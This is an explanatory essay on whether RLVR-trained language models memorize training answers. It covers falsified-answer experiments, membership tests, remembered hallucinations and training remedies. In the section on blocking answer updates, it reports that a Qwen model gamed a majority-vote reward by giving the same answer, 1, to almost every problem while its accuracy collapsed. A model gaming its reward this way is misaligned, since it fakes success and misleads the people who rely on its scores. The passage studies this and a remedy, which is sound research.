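A model that has memorized the answer might still output 4 on a version of the problem with different numbers. If it has instead learned a faulty way to calculate cube roots, its answer will probably change with the numbers. A conclusive test would need many altered versions, and the same test on the untrained model, which also sometimes answered 4.

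The run with 929725 also shows that held-out accuracy can rise when training reward doesn't. MATH-500 accuracy improved by 28 points even though the model never learned the reference answer. Much of that gain probably came from correcting the output format, since a reward for format alone brought the model to 65.4 percent.

### False answers in a larger training set

Wang and colleagues also falsified some of the answers in their set of 1,209 problems. They added or subtracted a random number of up to 10 and sometimes changed the sign. For fractions, they altered the numerator and denominator in a similar way. The table gives the average over six mathematics benchmarks after training with GRPO and with PPO:

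| Training set | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,209 problems, all original answers | 35.9 | 35.4 |
| 1,209 problems, 60 percent false answers | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| 1,209 problems, 90 percent false answers | 31.2 | 32.9 |
| The wind problem, original answer | 35.0 | 33.8 |

Even with about 725 false answers, the model lost only about a point. In RLVR, a false answer affects training only if the model happens to generate it, whereas supervised training would train the model on every false answer.

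With 90 percent false answers, about 121 problems still had their original answers. If the false answers had no effect, 121 usable problems should have worked at least as well as the wind problem alone, but under GRPO the average was 3.8 points lower. The model could probably produce some of the false answers, because they differed only slightly from the true ones, and it may have learned them. Weaker training could also explain the lower average, because only about 13 of the 128 problems in each step had usable answers, while the entropy bonus acted on all 128.

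The reward on the mislabeled problems would help distinguish these explanations. A model that reasons soundly should almost never earn it, so a steady rise would mean the model was learning false answers or the mistakes that lead to them. Wang and colleagues report only benchmark scores for these runs. Other developers could include a few dozen false answers in an ordinary training set and log the reward on them separately. The model would need to produce those false answers occasionally before training, because it can't learn an answer like 929725 from a reward it never receives.

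### Can a test recognize the training problems?

A membership test is meant to determine from a finished model whether a particular problem was in its training set. The usual tests check whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the problem's text. They suit pretraining because it makes the training text more likely. RLVR doesn't train the model to reproduce a given text, so it leaves a much weaker signal for these tests to detect.

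Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, look for reduced variety in the model's own solutions instead. In their test, called Self-Critique, the model first solves the problem by taking its most probable token at every step. It then receives its own solution with an instruction to solve the problem in a different way. The researchers record the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each position in both solutions. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two lists of entropies, with zeros added to the end of the shorter one, the score is

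$$\cos(E_1, E_2) \times \frac{\text{length of the shorter solution}}{\text{length of the longer solution}}$$

The cosine is close to 1 if the model's uncertainty was high and low at the same positions in both solutions. A high score suggests that the model followed much the same path despite the instruction to change it. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning had rewarded that path.

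The test was evaluated on models with controlled training data. For the mathematics runs, the training corpus of about 46,000 problems included half of the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 problems and excluded the other half. Other runs trained on two kinds of generated logic puzzle and used newly generated puzzles for comparison, so that pretraining could not explain the results.

The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen training problem a higher score than a randomly chosen problem from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5. Self-Critique averaged 0.70 on a Qwen model and 0.64 on a DeepSeek model, compared with 0.59 and 0.54 for the best existing method. These scores are better than chance but far too low to identify individual training problems reliably. Each AIME comparison has only 15 training problems and 15 others, so an AUC of 0.72 has a standard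 error of about 0.09.

Self-Critique did much worse on a larger training run. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) trained the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 170,000 prompts. At each stage, they held back 250 examples of each of four kinds and compared them with 250 of the same kind from the training data. On the mathematics problems from the reinforcement learning stage, Self-Critique had an AUC of 0.524. Guessing would give 0.5, and the standard error with groups of this size is about 0.026, so the two are indistinguishable. The best of the twelve methods averaged 0.529 over all stages and kinds of example.

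All twelve methods scored slightly above 0.5 on those mathematics problems, and the highest reached 0.571. This may be a slight effect of training, but every method was tested on the same 500 problems, so a chance difference between the two groups could also have raised all the scores.

Zhang and colleagues argue that small training sets and repeated passes make training data easier to detect, whereas developers usually make one or a few passes over large datasets. To test the effect of size, they increased a supervised fine-tuning set from 10,000 to 200,000 examples. By 100,000, the AUC of the method that performed best overall had fallen to nearly 0.5. Reinforcement learning may behave differently, and a better test for it would vary the number of passes over the same RLVR problems.

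Zhang and colleagues also warn about the choice of comparison problems. They found that a standard test based on probabilities separated general questions from programming tasks with an AUC of 0.908, even though the model had trained on neither. A high AUC may therefore mean only that the training and comparison problems are of different kinds.

This could have affected a third study, *LaRA*, in which Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) examine hidden states, the numbers that a model's layers compute as it reads a problem. They blank out key information in the problem and measure how far the hidden states shift, and in what direction, compared with the shifts for similar problems. They also reword the blanked problem to see how much the states vary. They expect the hidden states for a memorized problem to shift a lot when information is missing and vary little when the blanked problem is reworded.

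For each of three published models, Gwak and colleagues compared 30 olympiad-level problems from its reinforcement learning data with 30 problems from AIME 2026. The two groups come from different sources, so the test may partly detect differences in style or difficulty. The main results of the three studies are:

| Test | Trained model | Comparison problems | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique (Tao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Held-back AIME problems, new puzzles | 0.70 |
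| Self-Critique (Tao and colleagues) | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | Held-back AIME problems, new puzzles | 0.64 |
| Hidden states (Gwak and colleagues) | LIMR | AIME 2026 | 0.80 |
| Hidden states (Gwak and colleagues) | Eurus | AIME 2026 | 0.63 |
| Hidden states (Gwak and colleagues) | Olmo | AIME 2026 | 0.54 |
| Self-Critique (Zhang and colleagues) | Olmo 3, large training run | Held-back mathematics problems | 0.524 |

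Gwak and colleagues also trained two of their models further on 1,000 problems, including the 30 they were trying to detect. Any difference in kind between the two groups stays the same during this extra training, so a rise in the AUC would be better evidence of memorization. For LIMR, the AUC went from 0.80 to 0.72 after one more pass and to 0.81 after two. For Eurus, it rose from 0.63 to 0.68 and then 0.70. With 30 problems in each group, a single AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.06 to 0.07, so a rise of this size could easily be chance.

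### Recognizing a problem is not recalling its answer

Even a perfect membership test would not show that a model recalls answers. A model that has practiced a problem many times may follow the same sound derivation every time. Self-Critique would then give the problem a high score, although the derivation would still work with different numbers. Training gradually concentrates a model on a few solutions, which would cause this loss of variety even if the model had stored no answers.

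Failing to detect a problem doesn't rule out memorization either, because the model could recall the final answer while the text before it still varies between attempts. Changing the numbers, as in the wind example, is a more direct test because a recalled answer is then wrong. If training makes the model more likely to give the old answer to altered versions of its training problems, it has probably memorized that answer.

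### Remembering its own false statements

Better evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model memorize specific content from a rollout comes from factual questions rather than mathematics. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studied false statements that models make on the way to a correct answer. For example, a model might place Mount Everest in Arizona, correct itself, and still name the right mountain as the tallest. Because the final answer is correct, GRPO reinforces the whole rollout, including the statement about Arizona.

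Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models, four from the Qwen3 family and two from the Olmo family, on two sets of questions. The QuALITY questions are about articles and stories included in the models' additional pretraining, and the TriviaQA questions cover general knowledge. Each set had 3,609 training questions, and the main runs went through them once. When a question had both correct and incorrect rollouts, they picked a correct one at random and had another language model extract a false statement from it.

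They then turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement as one option and three plausible alternatives. Let $a_j(h)$ be 1 if the model at checkpoint $j$ picks the false statement $h$, and 0 otherwise. The memorization score is

$$m(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\,\text{after}} a_j(h) \;-\; a_{\text{before}}(h)$$

where the sum covers the $n$ saved checkpoints after the model was trained on the statement, and $a_{\text{before}}$ comes from the last checkpoint before that. If the model did not pick the statement before the update but picked it at three of six later checkpoints, the score is 0.5.

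For comparison, they collected false statements in the same way from the models' answers to questions that were not used in training. Averaged over the six models, the scores in percentage points were:

| Questions | Statements from rewarded rollouts | Statements from held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 5.66 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA | 4.01 | −0.13 |
| Average | 4.83 | 0.17 |

The scores in the last column are near zero, so the models probably didn't just become more confident in every answer they already tended to give. Rewarded statements scored higher for every model on both sets of questions. The probability of a model writing the statement in response to the question also jumped right after the update and stayed higher, so the effect doesn't depend on the multiple-choice format.

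The held-out comparison doesn't show which part of the training matters, because training on a question could make false statements about its subject more likely even if no rewarded rollout contained them. A closer comparison would use false statements from rollouts that answered the same questions incorrectly. GRPO penalizes those rollouts, so their statements should become less likely if the reward is the cause.

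A model retains a false statement after retracting it. On TriviaQA, no model's scores for retracted and unretracted statements differed by more than 0.18 points. Adding a small KL penalty lowered the average score on QuALITY by only about half a point. When the researchers replaced one of the alternatives with "none of the above", models chose that option 7.23 points less often after training on the false statement. Models could generally still recall statements learned in the first pass after a second.

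The effect was stronger for hard questions, which had few correct rollouts. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this is due to how GRPO calculates advantages. In a group of eight rollouts, GRPO reinforces a false statement about seven times as strongly if it appears in the only correct rollout as it would if it appeared in one of seven correct rollouts. But models may also have learned less about the subjects of hard questions, which would make their beliefs easier to change. Giving every correct rollout the same advantage would show how much of the effect comes from GRPO.

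Each reward carries at most one bit of information, but a single training pass still strengthened specific claims that the model had written itself. Training could also strengthen a correct final answer this way, even if the derivation before it was unsound.

The effect on false statements may be weaker in mathematics, where a false intermediate result usually leads to a wrong final answer, which training penalizes. A false remark about Mount Everest often doesn't affect the final answer, so the reward doesn't correct it. The effect is also modest, with the model choosing about five more false statements per hundred. The experiment shows that a model can memorize specific claims during reinforcement learning, but it doesn't measure how often a mathematics model memorizes the answers to its training problems.

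### Memorized before or during reinforcement learning

A model may have memorized benchmark answers in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can then make it give those answers more often, which raises held-out accuracy and could hide a decline in its reasoning.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues that random or wrong rewards can make a model produce answers it memorized in pretraining. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have been able to produce any correct answers it gives, whether from memory or by working them out. Random rewards also raised Qwen's score on the uncontaminated Operation puzzles, so recall can't explain every such gain.

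Tao and colleagues tried to separate memorization during pretraining from memorization during reinforcement learning. They used GSM8K, whose problems are widely believed to have leaked into pretraining data, and added half of its test problems to the reinforcement learning data of a small Qwen model. Self-Critique became much better at detecting the added problems when the comparison included only problems with weak signs of pretraining contamination. Random subsets of the same size brought no such improvement, so the smaller sample did not explain the result. Familiarity from pretraining can apparently mask the traces of reinforcement learning. If a membership test does not detect an old benchmark's problems, that is therefore weak evidence that they were absent from the reinforcement learning data.

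False reference answers are also useful here. If an experimenter invents them after the model's release, the model can't have learned them in pretraining. It may still guess one by chance, so the test has to measure how much more often the model gives them after training than before.

### Short answers

A model that stops writing out its reasoning may have memorized its answers, or it may be doing the calculation internally. For example, a model can write 83 directly after "47 + 36 =" and be just as accurate on sums it has never seen. Recall works only on problems the model has seen before, so answer length is not evidence of memorization unless someone also tests the model on new problems.

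One such test would have the model answer immediately, without reasoning, before and after training, on training problems and on new problems that were equally hard for it at the start. If immediate answers became more accurate on both sets, the model probably learned to do more of the computation internally. If they improved only on the training problems, the model more likely recalled the answers. The same test could show whether Llama had memorized answers in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, where many of its correct answers came without reasoning that supported them.

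## What interventions reveal about the cause

Many things change together during a training run, so the log alone rarely shows which one caused held-out accuracy to fall. Testing a remedy that changes one part of training gives better evidence, if everything else is the same in the comparison run. The remedies below meet that condition only partly, but each one makes some explanations less likely.

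### Updating only on unsolved problems

Chen and colleagues blame the fall in Pass@256 on continued training on problems that the model can already solve. To test this, they trained versions of their model that sampled eight rollouts per problem as usual but updated the weights only on problems with a chosen number of successes (none, one, four or eight). Training only on problems with no successes raised Pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the drops were larger at higher success counts.

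These versions differ both in how well the model already solved the problems and in whether training penalizes or reinforces its outputs. Unlike GRPO, the algorithm still updates the model when all eight rollouts get the same score. Every update penalizes the model's output when all eight fail and reinforces it when all eight succeed. Penalties may preserve variety and reinforcement may reduce it, whether or not the model could already solve the problem. Training on only the four failed rollouts from problems with four successes would help separate the two explanations.

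The problems that the model failed eight times also include many that it could solve within 256 tries. Chen and colleagues report only Pass@256 for this test, so we can't tell whether single answers became more accurate.

They also developed a less drastic method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG). It weights each problem by the expected gain in Pass@16 from a small increase in the problem's success rate $p$, which they estimate in the same way as for Pass@256. After eight failures, the probability density of $p$ is $9(1-p)^8$, so the weight is

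$$\int_0^1 16\,(1-p)^{15} \cdot 9\,(1-p)^8 \, dp = \frac{144}{24} = 6$$

The weight is about 2.09 after one success, 0.66 after two and 0.19 after three. BBG skips problems with four or more successes, because each of those counts would have less than 1 percent of the total weight. It keeps sampling problems until it has 512 with a nonzero weight, then updates the model.

BBG builds on W-RF, the variant that gives correct rollouts less weight than wrong ones. Chen and colleagues compared it with ordinary W-RF, with simpler rules for skipping solved problems, and with stopping W-RF early. Each cell gives Pass@1 followed by Pass@256:

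| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 |
| W-RF, 20 passes | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 |
| Skip problems with 8 successes | 76.2 / 94.4 | 36.5 / 77.6 | 32.6 / 80.2 |
| Skip problems with 6 or more | 73.6 / 96.0 | 37.9 / 77.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 |
| W-RF, stopped after 5 passes | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 |
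| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 |

BBG kept Pass@256 at about the base model's level while achieving most of the usual gain in Pass@1. On OlympiadBench, its Pass@256 was 4.8 points, or about 32 problems, higher than W-RF's. Each method was run only once, so differences of about a point mean little.

On these benchmarks, W-RF stopped after five passes came within 1.6 points of BBG on Pass@1 and within 1.7 points on Pass@256. Training less therefore preserves much of the model's breadth, even without a rule for choosing problems. BBG may also benefit partly from training less, because each of its steps updates the model on 512 problems, compared with 1,024 for the other methods.

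Every variant in the table ended with lower held-out Pass@1 than the full W-RF run, which suggests that updates on solved problems were not causing the plateau. Skipping only the problems with eight successes lowered the MinervaMath score by 6.3 points. Chen and colleagues found that some errors on this benchmark come from how the model presents its answers, so training on solved problems may have kept improving that presentation. The results support their explanation for the loss of Pass@256, but not the idea that training on solved problems is useless for Pass@1.

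### Adding failures to easy problems

Another remedy keeps the easy problems but makes the model fail on some of them. *Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou et al., 2026) argues that strong models stop improving on easy data because all the rollouts in a group succeed, which leaves GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from.

The Mixed-CUTS method samples sixteen rollouts per problem, eight of them in the ordinary way. In the other eight, the model picks every token after the first five by taking the five most likely candidates, discarding any with a probability below 3 percent, and choosing among the rest with equal probability. If the leading probabilities are 90, 5, 3, 1 and 0.5 percent, the first three candidates each get a one-in-three chance. The training program then calculates the advantages over all sixteen rollouts.

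Suppose all eight ordinary rollouts succeed but two of the eight exploratory ones fail. The mean reward is 0.875, so each failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each success gets +0.38. Liang and colleagues also claim that differences between solutions restore the training signal when every rollout is correct, but this can't happen with rewards of 0 and 1, because identical rewards make every advantage zero.

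They trained Qwen3-4B on MATH and, separately, on the harder DAPO problems. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write long reasoning before answering, and a non-thinking mode. Liang and colleagues trained and tested the model in non-thinking mode, with the thinking mode as a reference:

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 24.2 | 21.5 |
| GRPO on MATH | 86.4 | 32.5 | 26.6 |
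| Mixed-CUTS on MATH | 90.8 | 46.0 | 41.7 |
| GRPO on DAPO | 92.6 | 65.6 | 54.1 |
| Mixed-CUTS on DAPO | 93.8 | 67.5 | 56.0 |
| None, in thinking mode | 89.9 | 54.1 | 42.1 |

After training on MATH, the Mixed-CUTS model scored 15.1 points higher on AIME 2025 than the GRPO model. After training on the harder DAPO problems, it scored only 1.9 points higher. The missing-signal explanation predicts this pattern, because harder problems already produce failures. GRPO alone also did much better when trained on the harder problems, though the model may have learned more from them in other ways too.

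The timing is also evidence against overfitting. The two models trained on MATH diverged on AIME 2025 at about step 30. If the reported batch size of 128 counts problems, they had by then gone through only about half of the 7,500 training problems and had not seen any problem twice, so repetition can't have caused the stall.

Another possible explanation is that choosing less likely tokens led the model to use the long reasoning it had learned for thinking mode. Before any of this training, the model already scored 42.1 percent on AIME 2025 in thinking mode, almost exactly what it scored in non-thinking mode after training with Mixed-CUTS. Its answers also grew to more than 1,800 tokens with Mixed-CUTS, while the GRPO model's leveled off at about 1,200. Repeating the experiment with a model that has never had a thinking mode would test this explanation.

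Mixed-CUTS also changes the updates for problems that already produced both successes and failures. A token with a 3 percent probability may appear a third of the time in the exploratory rollouts, and training reinforces it whenever the answer is correct. This adds variety, much as the entropy bonus did in the single-problem runs. Using exploratory rollouts only when every ordinary one succeeds would isolate the effect of the missing signal.

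The choice of settings doesn't account for most of the gain. The default settings gave the best accuracy on AIME 2025, which Liang and colleagues also use for their main result, so the 41.7 percent may be slightly inflated. But even their worst settings reached 35.0 percent, well above GRPO's 26.6. The missing signal is therefore a credible cause of this plateau, but the evidence doesn't yet rule out longer reasoning or added variety as the explanation for the gain.

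### Blocking updates to the answer

If a model memorizes answers because training reinforces its answer tokens, blocking that reinforcement should reduce memorization. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for training without reference answers. In the standard version of this training, a rollout earns a reward if its answer matches the most common answer in its group.

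Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to hack this reward by making its answers agree, whether or not they were correct. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 out of 2, which included a point for correct formatting, while its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent. By the end, the model answered 1 to practically every problem. In one example, it correctly found that a function's two vertical asymptotes were at −2/3 and −1 and added these to get −5/3, but then gave 1 as its final answer.

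The remedy, outcome masking, applies no update to the tokens inside the answer box, while all other tokens still receive the rollout's advantage. Ye and colleagues also replaced the all-or-nothing vote with the share of answers that agree, and collected extra votes by having the model compare pairs of its solutions. Training stayed stable for ten passes with all three changes, but collapsed again when they removed only the mask.

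With partial masks, training remained stable when answer tokens received a quarter of the normal update, slowly deteriorated at half, and collapsed quickly at three quarters. The damage grew with the strength of the updates, which is good evidence that updates to the answer tokens caused the collapse.

Ye and colleagues trained a model with true answers and no mask, and it didn't collapse. It averaged 35.55 percent over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.19 percent for the masked model trained without true answers. No run combined the mask with true answers, so the mask's effect on answer memorization in ordinary RLVR remains untested. The results therefore do not show that the masked updates cause overfitting when the reference answers are correct.

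One could test this by training two copies of a model on true answers for many passes, one with the mask and one without, and comparing how far training and held-out accuracy diverge. The mask would also have to cover more than the box, because a model often writes something like "so the speed is 12.7" just before its final answer, and training could strengthen a memorized answer there.

### Changing the problems between passes

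Rewording a problem keeps its answer but makes its text less familiar. Changing its numbers also makes any memorized answer wrong.

Ye and colleagues' experiments include a limited test of rewording. One baseline, CoReward, asks each question in two wordings and uses the most common answer to one version to reward answers to the other. Compared with ordinary majority voting, CoReward raised the nine-benchmark average by 2.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B-Base but lowered it by 0.4 points for a Llama model and 0.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. Its performance also deteriorated over ten passes. Rewording can't prevent a collapse in which the model gives the same wrong answer to both versions. Because the experiment doesn't use reference answers, it also provides little evidence about memorization of correct answers.

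A more informative experiment would use true answers and train three copies of a model for the same number of passes through the training problems. On each pass, the first copy would see the original text, the second would see the problems newly reworded, and the third would see them with new numbers. If rewording alone improved held-out accuracy, the model had probably been relying on familiar text. If only new numbers helped, memorized answers and the benefit of fresh problems would both be likely explanations. Testing the first copy on training problems with altered numbers would help distinguish between them.

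### Restarting from successful solutions

Zeng and colleagues tried to preserve what their model had forgotten during its long run. Their method, RLoop, trains the model with reinforcement learning for 200 steps and saves the successful rollouts. It then returns to the weights from the start of those 200 steps and fine-tunes them on the saved rollouts for problems that the model had solved less than 10 percent of the time. The fine-tuned model becomes the starting point for the next 200 steps.

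They compared three such cycles with 600 steps of ordinary training:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, ordinary → RLoop | Pass@32, ordinary → RLoop |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 31.0 → 37.6 | 63.3 → 73.3 |
| MinervaMath | 18.4 → 19.9 | 29.6 → 32.6 |
| Omni-MATH | 19.8 → 21.0 | 30.0 → 37.0 |
| MATH-500 | 56.8 → 58.9 | 70.2 → 80.0 |

The baseline was the ordinary run's best checkpoint on AIME 2024 rather than its last, so RLoop's advantage doesn't come from comparison with a model that had already declined. But AIME 2024 also showed the largest accuracy gain, from 31.04 to 37.60 percent, partly because, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, it was used to select checkpoints. On the other benchmarks, accuracy rose by only 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. The reported 9 percent improvement is relative to the baseline's average of 31.5 percent, so it amounts to about 2.9 points.

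RLoop and ordinary training both made about 36 passes over the same 17,000 problems, so the number of passes alone probably didn't cause the ordinary run to decline. Forgetting within each 200-step phase was similar for both methods, but RLoop had less forgetting from one phase to the next. This suggests that much of the lasting damage builds up when the weights change for a long time without a reset.

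The reset may also help by keeping the optimization stable. RLoop's gradient norm stayed below 0.3, while the ordinary run ended when its gradient norm exploded. RLoop also trains the model more on hard problems, which could raise Pass@32 without affecting forgetting.

Zeng and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the variety of solutions that different checkpoints produce. Fine-tuning on the same number of solutions from a single checkpoint would test this. If that worked as well, the variety across checkpoints would not be the reason for the improvement.

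### Stopping early

Early stopping means keeping a checkpoint from before the end of training. Whether it helps depends on the measure. In the W-RF run, Pass@1 was highest after 20 passes and Pass@256 was highest after five. The later checkpoint is therefore better for someone who needs one reliable answer, and the earlier one for someone who can check 256 attempts.

The pass-5 checkpoint also differs from the final checkpoint of a run planned for five passes. It was saved a quarter of the way through a 20-pass cosine schedule, when the learning rate was still about 85 percent of its peak. In a five-pass run, the learning rate would have fallen to near zero by then, and the smaller final updates might have led to a different result.

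The problems used to choose a checkpoint give a biased estimate of its accuracy. Suppose a run has twenty equally good checkpoints, each with a 40 percent chance of solving any problem. If each checkpoint answers 100 problems once, the standard error is 4.9 points, and the best of the twenty will score about 49 percent on average, nine points above its true accuracy. If the last checkpoint then scored 40 percent, the model would appear to have overfitted, although its accuracy had not changed. Testing the chosen checkpoint on 100 other problems would give 40 percent on average.

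A proper split therefore needs three sets of problems: one for training, one for choosing the checkpoint and one for reporting the result. With 600 problems, the split might be 400, 100 and 100. The reported accuracy would have a standard error of 4.9 points, compared with 3.5 if all 200 held-out problems were used for the final test. Using 200 problems for each purpose would bring the standard error back to 3.5 points but halve the training set.

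That may be worthwhile, because Tan and colleagues found that moderate reuse of training problems did little harm. But even their smaller training sets had more than 200 problems, so reuse could do more harm here.

Sampling more answers per problem reduces the role of luck in choosing a checkpoint, without requiring more problems. With sixteen answers per problem in the example above, the best of the twenty checkpoints would score about 42 percent instead of 49. The chosen checkpoint could still happen to suit those problems, so the final test needs different problems.

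When there are too few problems for separate selection and test sets, experimenters can divide the held-out problems into two halves. They choose a checkpoint on the first half and test it on the second, then swap the halves and average the two results. Every held-out problem then contributes to the reported accuracy, and no checkpoint is tested on the problems used to select it. The two rounds may choose different checkpoints, so the average measures how well the selection procedure works, not the accuracy of one model.
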